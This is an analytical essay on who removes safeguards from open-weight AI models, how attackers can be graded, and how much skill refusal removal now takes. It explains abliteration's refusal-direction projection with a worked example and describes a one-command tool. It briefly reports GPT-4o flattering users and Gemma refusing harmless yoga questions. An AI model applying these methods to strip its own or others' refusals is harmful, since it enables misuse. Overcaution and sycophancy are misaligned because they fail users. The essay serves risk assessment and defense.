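# Who tampers with open-weight AI models, how much skill it takes, and which attackers safeguards should stop

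## Background: open weights, safeguards and the people who remove them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine, though a model has billions of weights, and they are set through training, not by hand.

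When a developer keeps a model's weights private, it runs the model on its own computers, and users send in requests and get answers back. If it instead publishes the weights on a public site, usually Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, users can download them and run the model without the developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came out this way. People often call such models "open source", although most of their developers withhold the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

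Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which most universities and small companies can't afford, but they can study and adapt a model that somebody else has published. A hospital can run a published model without sending patient records to anybody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced published models only several months behind the best private ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a private model will probably appear in a published one soon afterward.

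### What a developer gives up at release

The developer of a private model can monitor how people use it, close an abuser's account and replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a private model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to.

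The developer also could not have seen who was affected. After release, a developer cannot monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Bengio and colleagues think removing a model from a hosting site is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else saved or reposted.

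A developer can therefore publish a model's weights at any time but cannot make them private again. It has to take any measures against misuse before release or build them into the weights. Z.AI, for example, let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights last. Filters that screen requests and answers are not enough after release, because they are separate programs that anyone running the model can leave out.

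### Refusing and not knowing

Safeguards built into the weights work in two different ways. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. Later, in refusal training, the developer trains the model on further examples until it declines dangerous requests. Any hazardous knowledge the model learned in pretraining is still in the weights.

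The alternative is to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model by removing texts that contain it before pretraining starts. An attacker then has to teach the model what was left out, which requires the hazardous material as well as computing time, whereas undoing refusal training only requires changing how the model responds.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on the same data without documents about dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons). They then simulated an attack by training the models further on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining have tended to fail within several hundred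 steps. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found in the same experiments. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of science but does little about simple dispositions such as toxicity, and that its value is still an open question for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss was given both refusal training and a filter on hazardous biology, and Casper and colleagues cite the study as a case where the filtering was ineffective. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues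 (2026) argue that filtering's measured advantage can depend on how the attack is set up, and they define resistance only relative to a specified attack.

Some researchers instead try to remove knowledge after pretraining, which they call unlearning. This has mostly proved fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small models, of up to about a billion weights, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker must train each model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. For the largest model, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 150,000 after filtering and unlearning. When they trained the model against medical texts at intervals throughout pretraining, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only about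 fifteen novels' worth of text, and nobody knows what the figures would be for a frontier model and real weapons knowledge.

### Ways of altering a released model

Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activity so that a safeguard no longer works. In jailbreaking, by contrast, a user words a request to get past the safeguard and leaves the model unchanged. Jailbreaks threaten both private and open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that direct changes to weights or internal activity threaten only open-weight models. Some companies do, however, let customers train a private model further through a controlled service.

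Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as teaching them legal drafting or a minority language, but the same process can train a model to comply with dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse such requests.

Training an adapter is a cheaper way to get a similar result. In the best-known version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of additional numbers. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as compact enough for small devices. People can share an adapter file without the model it modifies.

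Abliteration removes a model's refusals without retraining, by editing out the internal direction that carries them. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. People merge a stripped model, one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, with another model to give it the other's strengths.

Compression stores a model's weights less precisely so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues list it among the changes that a tester should try, since it may disturb a safeguard as a side effect. But unlike the other changes, compressing a model is not evidence of what anyone intends to do with it. If the compressed copy was made from a stripped model, someone had already removed the safeguards before compressing it.

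### Four roles

Talk of "people who tamper with models" tends to run together four activities that need different skills and carry different intentions.

A producer removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result. A redistributor repackages an existing stripped model, usually by compressing it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of public repositories, found that producers and redistributors are mostly separate groups, with no sign of explicit coordination. Some redistributors convert whatever others publish, stripped or not.

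People who download open-weight models may be curious, annoyed by a model that refuses harmless questions, or planning some misuse. Automatic software also downloads old models repeatedly without putting them to any real use, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had to clean Hugging Face's download records before using them in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. One popular program for running models, for example, downloads the same small, outdated model as part of its routine testing.

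The last role is using a stripped model to do harm. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of stripped models in cybercrime, describes criminals who run malicious services on these models. They may not have altered the models themselves, or know how to.

It matters to keep the roles apart because users who lack the skill to remove safeguards can still run a stripped copy that somebody else has published. Bengio and colleagues are right that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards themselves. But as Tse and colleagues note about their own grades of attacker, a capable team can do the difficult part once, and ordinary users can then download and run the result.

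### What someone can do, and who they are

An attacker tier groups attackers by skill, money, equipment and time, regardless of motive. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A population is a real group of people, such as hobbyists, criminals or the staff of a state weapons program. A person's population doesn't determine their tier. Criminals can range from people who can barely install software to leaders of engineering teams, and a hobbyist with no wish to hurt anyone may be more skilled than any of them.

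Cybersecurity has for some time treated an attacker's type and skill separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats. STIX has one field for the type of actor, such as criminal, hacker or terrorist, and another for sophistication, with seven levels from "none" to "strategic", so analysts still have to assess sophistication when they know the actor's type.

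Confusing tiers, populations and roles leads to wrong counts. In 10a Labs' data, a single account published 192 stripped models, and other accounts turned those into roughly 1,800 compressed copies. Counting repositories gives about 2,000, but only one account did the stripping. The data don't show how many people used any of the copies to hurt someone. That number could be zero, or it could be far more than 2,000, since any number of people can run the same file.

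### Strong against whom?

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A defender can at most make tampering harder, and how much that helps depends on the attacker's resources. A safeguard that takes a month of skilled work to remove would stop nearly every hobbyist working alone but would hardly slow a government laboratory.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes content filters outside the model as trivial to disable, but still recommends them as protection against unsophisticated actors. These judgements are consistent because they concern different attackers.

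When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, it instead tested what a highly capable attacker could do. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model for biological, chemical and cyber harm with the company's own training tools, and concluded that it still did not reach the level of danger that OpenAI calls "High". Few attackers could match that effort, so the result applies to many of them. The test did not measure whether the model's refusals would survive tampering by a hobbyist.

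Developers often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang read the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced"; several policies described no attacker at all. A claim that a safeguard is strong can't be checked unless the developer states a target tier, which is the strongest tier of attacker that the safeguard was designed and tested to stop. The right target tier for a model depends on what tampering now requires and who is known to attempt it.

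## Choosing a scale for grading attackers

A developer that wants to state a target tier can pick it from one of several existing scales. RAND, an American research organisation, and the maintainers of STIX built their scales for computer security, where an attacker tries to break into somebody else's system. Zhang and Tse and colleagues built theirs for people who misuse AI models. The scales measure different things, so the same person can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

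### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) defined five levels of "operational capacity" in a report on how AI companies can protect the weights of private models from theft. Each level compares an operation with an imaginary team that has a set amount of time and money for that one job. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

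| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional experience in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking equipment |
| 3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
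| 4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover |
| 5 | 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it, and the budget grows a millionfold from level 1 to level 5. RAND also gave the levels titles, such as "amateur attempts" for level 1 and "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for level 3, but warned that the definition overrides the title, so an incompetent criminal gang doesn't count as level 3.

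RAND acknowledged that attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and access to the target. It deliberately combined these in one scale so that companies could match more dangerous models with stronger security. Level 3 therefore includes both the ten professionals and insiders, such as a senior researcher acting alone, who has far less money and hacking skill but can already open the right files. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That is sensible for planning a security budget, but readers can't tell from "level 3" what an attacker is able to do.

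### The step that open weights remove

RAND considered 38 ways to get at secret weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. An attacker needs none of these for an open-weight model, because the weights can simply be downloaded. RAND left such models out of its study because there is no point in guarding a file that is already public.

According to RAND, a thief who has stolen a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, to run it. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Developers of open-weight models publish the architecture along with the weights, so a student with a rented server already has what a level 5 operation would be trying to get.

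RAND's levels also measure the wrong expertise, because they count people who know information security rather than people who can train models. The scale ranks a ten-person ransomware crew well above a graduate student in machine learning who has trained dozens of models but never broken into anything. If nobody in the crew has ever trained a model, the student would probably be better at removing a safeguard.

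This affects arguments that rely on RAND's levels. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy, as quoted by Zhang, that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to manage a theft at level 3. The difficulty of theft protects a private model, but that protection ends once a developer publishes the weights.

RAND's practice of stating headcount, time and budget does carry over. A developer that claims its safeguard stops "skilled attackers" could instead say that it stops one person with several weeks and $10,000. It would also have to say what that person knows about training models, which RAND had no reason to ask.

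### Skill without money

STIX grades skill on its own. OASIS Open's *STIX v2.1* (2025) defines the seven grades, which in outline are:

- **None:** has average computer skills and runs tools without understanding them.
- **Minimal:** uses well-known scripts against well-known weaknesses, with little idea of how they work.
- **Intermediate:** has the skills of an IT professional, plans attacks with existing toolkits and can adapt them slightly.
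- **Advanced:** has a background in software development and writes new tools for weaknesses that others have published.
- **Expert:** finds weaknesses that nobody has published.
- **Innovator:** belongs to a well-funded team that discovers new weaknesses and invents new kinds of attack.
- **Strategic:** works for a state and can plant weaknesses in products while a company is designing or making them.

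OASIS Open, the standards body behind STIX, grades resources separately from skill, in six steps from a lone individual to a government. It does so because a highly skilled attacker may have almost no money, while someone who can barely run a script may have a crime ring's resources. It also lists ten motives separately, including ideology, personal gain and personal satisfaction (which covers curiosity and thrill-seeking).

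The separation breaks down in the top grades. An innovator is well funded by definition and a strategic attacker works for a state, so a highly skilled attacker with neither funding nor a state employer can't rise above "expert". The upper grades also describe skills that have little to do with tampering, such as hiding malicious code deep in an operating system.

The lower grades apply better to model tampering. They depend on whether someone understands a tool, can adapt it, or could have written it, and these distinctions also hold for tampering tools. Someone who clicks through a turnkey tool, which performs a tampering method automatically, is at "none" or "minimal", while someone who writes a working program from a published method is at "advanced". Both may remove a model's safeguards equally well, but only the second is likely to know what to try if the tool fails on the next model.

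### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang rewrote the STIX grades for AI and added five more scales. An attacker gets a separate tier on each scale.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts a model through an existing interface | Intermediate: runs and controls a private copy | Advanced: builds workflows and tools around models | Expert: changes the weights directly | Pioneer: makes breakthroughs |
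| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed | Aware: can follow a protocol | Educated: can plan an approach | Skilled: works and solves problems alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery |
| Organization | Siloed: one to four people who all do everything | Group: about 4–12, informal leader | Specialized: 12–30, defined roles | Structured: 30–100, central command | Institutional: 100 or more, knowledge outlasts members |
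| Infrastructure | General: whatever the public can get | Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls | Dedicated: purpose-built and self-controlled | Extensive: large, lasting facilities | (none) |
| Money | Minimal: under $1,000 | Low: up to $50,000 | Moderate: up to $1 million | High: up to $10 million | Substantial: over $10 million |
| Time | Impulsive: under a day | Expedient: up to a week | Deliberate: up to a month | Sustained: up to six months | Enduring: longer |

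The infrastructure row covers what an attacker already controls, while the money row covers what the attacker could still buy, including other people's labour.

Zhang bases the money tiers on what real attackers have spent. A study Zhang uses found that nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which falls in the "moderate" tier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin. Few attackers have spent that much, and Zhang treats the top tier as provisional.

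The time tiers have weaker support. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a database of American terrorism cases, but planning time is known for only 272 of the 1,360 cases. About one in five of those took ten days or less to plan. For hacking, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices. The median was fourteen days in 2025. Neither source measures how long anyone spends tampering with a model. They also cover different stages of an attack, since the terrorism data is about preparation and Mandiant's is about the period after a break-in. Zhang admits this mismatch and treats both as rough proxies.

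### Why one ladder is too few

Technical sophistication in this matrix means skill with AI models. The second row covers knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking, and there is no reason to expect people with more of one to have more of the other. For example, a virologist may never have used any AI tool beyond a chatbot, and a programmer who fine-tunes models every week may not know how to keep a cell culture alive.

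Skill with models affects whether an attacker can remove a safeguard, while knowledge of the subject affects what the attacker gains from removing it. Zhang points out that someone with deep expertise needs only marginal help from a model, whereas someone without it may depend on the model for steps an expert would find routine. Uplift, the improvement over what a person could do without the model, therefore depends on how much the person already knows.

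Zhang works through two cases. The first is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with little money, several months and access to a university laboratory. Zhang would test whether a model helps this attacker with planning, and would recruit people with doctorates to stand in for the graduate. The second is a criminal group of five with moderate funds, some fluency in AI and little knowledge of its targets. For the group, Zhang would test whether the model fills gaps in knowledge and speeds up research on targets. A developer that called both attackers "moderately capable" would probably use the same test for both and learn little about either.

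Even the knowledge row is too coarse if a grader fills it in only once per attacker. The same gang can be "aware" in hacking and "uninformed" in biology, so each grade needs to specify a subject.

The full matrix can't be used to set a target tier, which is the strongest tier that a safeguard should stop, because it doesn't put attackers in order. With five tiers on five attributes and four on the sixth, it allows 12,500 profiles, and most pairs of them can't be ranked. One attacker is clearly stronger than another only if they score at least as high on all six attributes and higher on at least one. A rich gang with no biologist and a poor cell with one, for example, can't be ranked. RAND's single scale was useful because it put all attackers in one order, though this also made it crude.

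A reasonable compromise is to rank attackers by what they can do to a model and record their knowledge of the harmful subject separately.

### The four attacker tiers

Tse and colleagues provide that order. They distinguish four types of actor by the changes each can make to a released model:

- **Ordinary users** don't modify weights. They run models with existing software and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made ways around a safeguard.
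- **Skilled developers** have the computing power of a single server and use public tools for fine-tuning, training adapters and editing models.
- **Professional teams** have the engineers to retrain all of a model's weights, edit the model, build agents on top of it and make the whole system run efficiently.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

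These types are a better basis for a target tier than RAND's levels because they describe tampering and exclude break-ins. They also describe attackers that a tester can imitate. For example, to test a safeguard against skilled developers, a company can give a competent engineer one server and the public tools, then check whether the engineer can defeat it.

Tse and colleagues' attacker types set no headcounts, budgets or deadlines, so two companies could both claim to have tested against a "professional team" when one used three engineers for a week and the other used thirty for a year. A developer that uses the types should add those numbers, and RAND's table shows how. The types also don't account for knowledge of biology or hacking.

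### Three attackers, graded

Three hypothetical attackers show how the scales relate to each other. The first is a hobbyist who writes interactive fiction with a model running on a home gaming computer. The hobbyist is tired of the model refusing whenever a scene turns violent, and would spend a weekend and perhaps a hundred dollars to stop the refusals.

The second is a gang of eight who trick people into sending them money. One member, a programmer, has used rented servers to connect a downloaded model to the gang's messaging accounts. The gang has about $300,000 and expects its current scheme to last three months.

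The third is an extremist cell of three people who have $5,000 between them and are willing to wait a year. One has a master's degree in microbiology and works in a university laboratory. All three use chatbots about as well as anyone else.

| | Role-play hobbyist | Fraud gang | Extremist cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Intermediate | Advanced | Basic |
| Knowledge of biology | Uninformed | Uninformed | Educated |
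| Knowledge of hacking | Uninformed | Aware | Uninformed |
| Organization | Siloed | Group | Siloed |
| Infrastructure | General | General | Privileged |
| Money | Minimal | Moderate | Low |
| Time | Expedient | Sustained | Enduring |
| **Attacker tier** | **Ordinary user** | **Skilled developer** | **Ordinary user** |

A second grader could dispute a good deal of this.

Graders could disagree about the hobbyist's time, because Zhang defines it as how long an attacker pursues a harmful objective, and the hobbyist doesn't have one. The grade above counts the weekend the hobbyist would spend removing refusals. Someone who counted years of tinkering with models would choose "enduring", but the hobbyist would stay in the same attacker tier.

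How a scale treats ready-made tools does change an attacker's tier. Suppose the hobbyist runs a ready-made tool that changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses. Zhang grades people by the most advanced thing they can do with a model, and places changing the weights at "expert". OASIS Open's definitions put someone who runs a tool without understanding it in the lowest tier. Tse and colleagues' scale could support either grade, because its ordinary users rely on ready-made bypass tools but don't modify weights, and the hobbyist has used a ready-made tool to modify weights.

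Such cases are becoming common. Michigan Public reported that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but became far easier in the months before May 2026.

It seems best to keep the hobbyist among the ordinary users and say that ordinary users can now do one more thing. The hobbyist has no more skill, money or equipment than on Friday. If everyone who ran such a tool counted as a skilled developer, that tier would include many people who can't develop anything, and a model's developer could claim that a safeguard stops ordinary users even though a free program can defeat it. This choice departs slightly from the wording of Tse and colleagues, whose ordinary users never change weights.

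The gang raises a different problem, because its grade depends on whether it hires. Its programmer can use public tools on a rented server, which fits a skilled developer. But $300,000 would pay for several engineers, and Zhang counts hiring among the uses of money. A grader could therefore choose "skilled developer" for the gang as it is now or "professional team" for what it could become by next month. The gang is also hard to place on RAND's scale, because it has a level 3 budget but far fewer than ten experienced security professionals. Zhang's matrix allows a range instead of a single tier, and a range is more accurate here, as long as the grader says that the upper end assumes hiring.

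The gang's other grades are open to argument too. Its eight members make it a "group", but if the programmer only programs and the others only talk to victims, it has the defined roles of a "specialized" organization. The gang rents its servers, and Zhang's definitions count commercially available computing as "general". But Zhang grades the five-person criminal group's infrastructure as "dedicated", a tier for equipment that attackers control themselves, despite describing it as rented. Zhang also describes that group's fluency with AI as intermediate but grades it "advanced". If the taxonomy's designer can mix up neighbouring tiers, other graders will too.

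Zhang's matrix also has no place to record the gang's strongest skill, persuading pensioners to hand over their savings, because it covers only hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

Graders would probably disagree about the cell's microbiologist. A master's degree shows that someone can plan an approach, which meets the standard for "educated". The next tier, "skilled", requires carrying out the work and solving problems without help, and much of that ability comes only from practice. A grader who gives weight to the microbiologist's laboratory job might choose "skilled", while another might object that the grade would describe only one of the three members. It is usually right to grade knowledge by the most knowledgeable member, because the others can follow instructions, but the cell then depends on that person staying. The cell's laboratory access is only "privileged", because the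 university can withdraw it at any time.

None of this would move the cell out of the lowest attacker tier, where it sits with people who want more violent fiction, because the tiers measure ability to tamper and the cell has none. It may not need to tamper, since it could download a model that someone else has stripped of its safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by CTC at West Point, reports that the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on abliterated models in a pilot test of models' responses to terrorist misuse. A grader who wrote only "ordinary user" for the cell would be correct but would leave out the main reason to worry about it, which the grader could include by writing "ordinary user, with graduate training in microbiology".

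## Judging how much skill it takes to remove refusals

The hobbyist who removes a model's refusals over a weekend relies on a discovery from June 2024. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal. The models answered most harmful requests when the pattern was removed. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

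### The refusal direction

A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space, so moving the point along one of them makes the model's output more cheerful, for example, or more truthful.

To look for a direction that controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

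*r* = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Quirks of individual prompts tend to cancel out in the averages, so *r* mostly reflects what separates the two sets. Activations vary between layers and tokens, so every model has many candidates for *r*. The researchers tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing little else.

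Removing a direction means projecting it out, which is to subtract from every activation the part that lies along *r*. If *u* is *r* shrunk or stretched to length 1, and *x* is an activation, the new activation is:

*x′* = *x* − (*u* · *x*) *u*

The dot product *u* · *x* (matching entries multiplied together, then added up) measures how far *x* extends in the direction of *u*.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Then *r*, the difference between the averages, is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation (4, 7) has a dot product with *u* of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8, so the projection subtracts 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6). A harmless prompt at (1, 3) has a dot product of 3, so the projection subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and also leaves (−0.8, 0.6).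 The two prompts differed only along *r*, so the later layers receive the same input for both and can't refuse one while answering the other.

A third prompt, at (8, 4), moves to (3.2, −2.4). It differed from the first prompt only at right angles to *r*, and the two are still 5 apart. The projection removes only differences along *r*. Because there are thousands of dimensions, removing one leaves nearly everything the model needs for other work. After the edit, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. But scores dropped consistently on a test of truthfulness, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects close to those that models learn to refuse.

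Arditi and colleagues also applied the subtraction to the weights that produce the activations. This has exactly the same effect but only has to be done once, and anyone can then save and share the altered model. The computing cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Unlike fine-tuning, the edit needed no examples of harmful answers.

On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 23% of the time when the researchers kept its default system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Without that prompt, it complied 80% of the time. Anyone running a downloaded model can delete the system prompt, so the 80% figure is the one to use when judging the safeguard.

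### Whether one direction is enough

Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof. They warned that their findings might not hold for larger models, and that the direction they identified might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other separated a model's representation of harmfulness from that of refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that they have different directions. Steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect,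 but removing one left other components of refusal in place.

The exact geometry matters less for grading attackers than whether the simple edit works. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) tested the edit on a model with 320 billion weights, more than four times the size of the largest in the 2024 study. The edit cut refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points. The edited model still refused 62% of prompts about violence in one test set, but only 16% of prompts about chemical and biological harm in another. Each figure is based on fewer than thirty prompts, so the gap is uncertain, but developers have no reason to expect from these results that the most dangerous refusals will be the hardest to remove.

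### From research code to one command

Arditi and colleagues published their code with the paper. According to 10a Labs, anyone who wanted to remove a model's refusals still needed a working knowledge of its internals, because they had to load the weights, find the refusal direction in the activations and change the weights with a Python program.

Other people then shared scripts that did much of this, so users didn't have to do the programming themselves. But Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the results depended on which layer the user edited and how strongly. A poor choice could leave the refusals in place or damage the model, and the user still needed the judgement to recognise which had happened and try again.

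Heretic, a free program by the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, automates that judgement. It tries many versions of the edit, measures how often each edited model refuses and how far its behaviour on harmless prompts has drifted from the original, and searches for a version that keeps both low. 10a Labs describes the process as a single command. NPR, the American public radio network, reports that it takes two lines of instructions and sometimes only a few minutes. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), a paper on defending models against such edits, states that Heretic requires no expertise in machine learning.

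Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing refusals used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. He exaggerates how much skill it used to take. Arditi had no institutional affiliation and began the project with Obeso in a mentoring programme, and 10a Labs found roughly 640 accounts that had published models with their refusals removed before Heretic was released. It would be fairer to say that the job used to require someone who could program in Python and had learned how language models work. Whether a laptop is enough now depends on the model, since the edit to the 320-billion-weight model needed eight data-centre chips.

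### Did Heretic cause the surge?

10a Labs traced stripped models on Hugging Face by publication date. It found no Heretic models in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals (models that a producer stripped, not repackaged copies). Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, and the number of producers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

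Heretic is probably not responsible for the whole increase, because Hugging Face as a whole was growing. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its users and public models both nearly doubled in 2025. AI World (2025) found that by August 27 of that year people had already uploaded more models than in all of 2024, so the acceleration began before Heretic existed. It continued afterwards. Later Hugging Face figures, quoted by Constellation Research, show 180 to 210 new models a day derived from Alibaba's Qwen alone in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, two days of Qwen derivatives of all kinds outnumber a month's newly stripped models.

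General growth can't explain all of the increase, though. A doubling over a year is much slower than a rise from zero to 132 in a month, and the output of stripped models nearly quadrupled.

The comparison with 89 a month may overstate the jump, because 89 is an average over almost two years. If output was climbing throughout, it would already have been well above 89 a month by October 2025.

It is unclear how many Heretic models replaced models that people would have made some other way. If 132 models were 55.5% of November's output, the total was about 238, and about 106 came from other methods or carried no sign of the tool. That is more than the old average of 89, which suggests that Heretic mostly added to production. But if producers had already reached 180 models a month by October, the older methods lost about 74 in November, and more than half of Heretic's 132 were substitutes. Some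 of the 106 may also be Heretic models, because across the full period 21% of originals have no information about the technique, and another 17% are identifiable as abliterated but not by which tool. In that case, the older methods produced even less.

A turnkey tool doesn't change what people do until they hear about it. Heretic's code was public for a month before the first labelled models appeared. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, dates the code repository to September 21, 2025. When the index checked it on September 30, it had one star, the mark that users give to projects they like.

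Heretic very probably caused most of the November jump. The two monthly averages differ by 249 models, but the net increase could be much smaller.

### New producers or newly interested ones

The number of producers also grew faster, from about 29 new accounts a month (about 640 in 22 months) to about 92 a month (at least 415 in four and a half months). Some people may run several accounts, but there is no obvious reason why the number of accounts per person would have tripled.

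One explanation is that Heretic enabled people who previously couldn't remove refusals to do so. Another is that it attracted people who already had the skill and were willing to spend ten minutes on the job, but not a weekend. 10a Labs recorded what the accounts published but not what their owners knew, so its data fit both. A trial that gave novices either Heretic or a script from 2024 would distinguish between the two explanations much better than any count of accounts.

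Of the producers who used Heretic, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. The true gap may be wider, because Heretic's users had much less time to publish a second model. But this is weak evidence that the newcomers are committed, since a second model takes a Heretic user almost no extra work, while fine-tuning requires another training run. One account used Heretic on 72 families of models in 79 days, which suggests automation more than dedication. A comparison with the older abliteration software is fairer and shows a modest gap, with an average of 4.6 models per Heretic user and 3.5 per user of the older software.

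None of this shows that Heretic led more people to use stripped models. 10a Labs also tracked applications built on such models, and their growth sped up in mid-2025, months before production of stripped models surged. The faster growth in applications coincided with improvements in software that makes models easy to download and run.

The uncertainty about who the new producers are matters less than it might seem for setting a target tier. Someone can check how much skill a tool requires by trying it, without knowing how many people have used it.

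### Expert by definition

Zhang places changes to the weights in an "expert" tier that explicitly includes abliteration, along with fine-tuning and even pretraining. Zhang submitted the taxonomy in June 2026, seven months after Heretic's first surge, and released it that August. *Decoy Direction Optimization*, which appeared in September, treats automated abliteration as a low-barrier method and the one used in most tampering.

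Zhang's placement was reasonable when people had to understand the weights to change them. The tiers are also roughly cumulative, so an expert should be able to do what people in the lower tiers can do, such as connecting a model to other software and having it carry out tasks in several steps. A person who has run one command may be able to do none of that. Zhang calls the scale a heuristic, but a grader who follows the wording would put this person in the same tier as someone who can train a model from scratch.

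The mistake matters when a developer uses the scale to decide what to test. A developer that sets its target at "advanced", one tier below "expert", would leave weight editing out of its tests. It could honestly report that its refusal training withstood every attacker up to that tier, even though an ordinary user with Heretic could remove the refusals within hours. A developer that tested abliteration and saw its safeguard fail could still wrongly conclude that only experts pose a threat.

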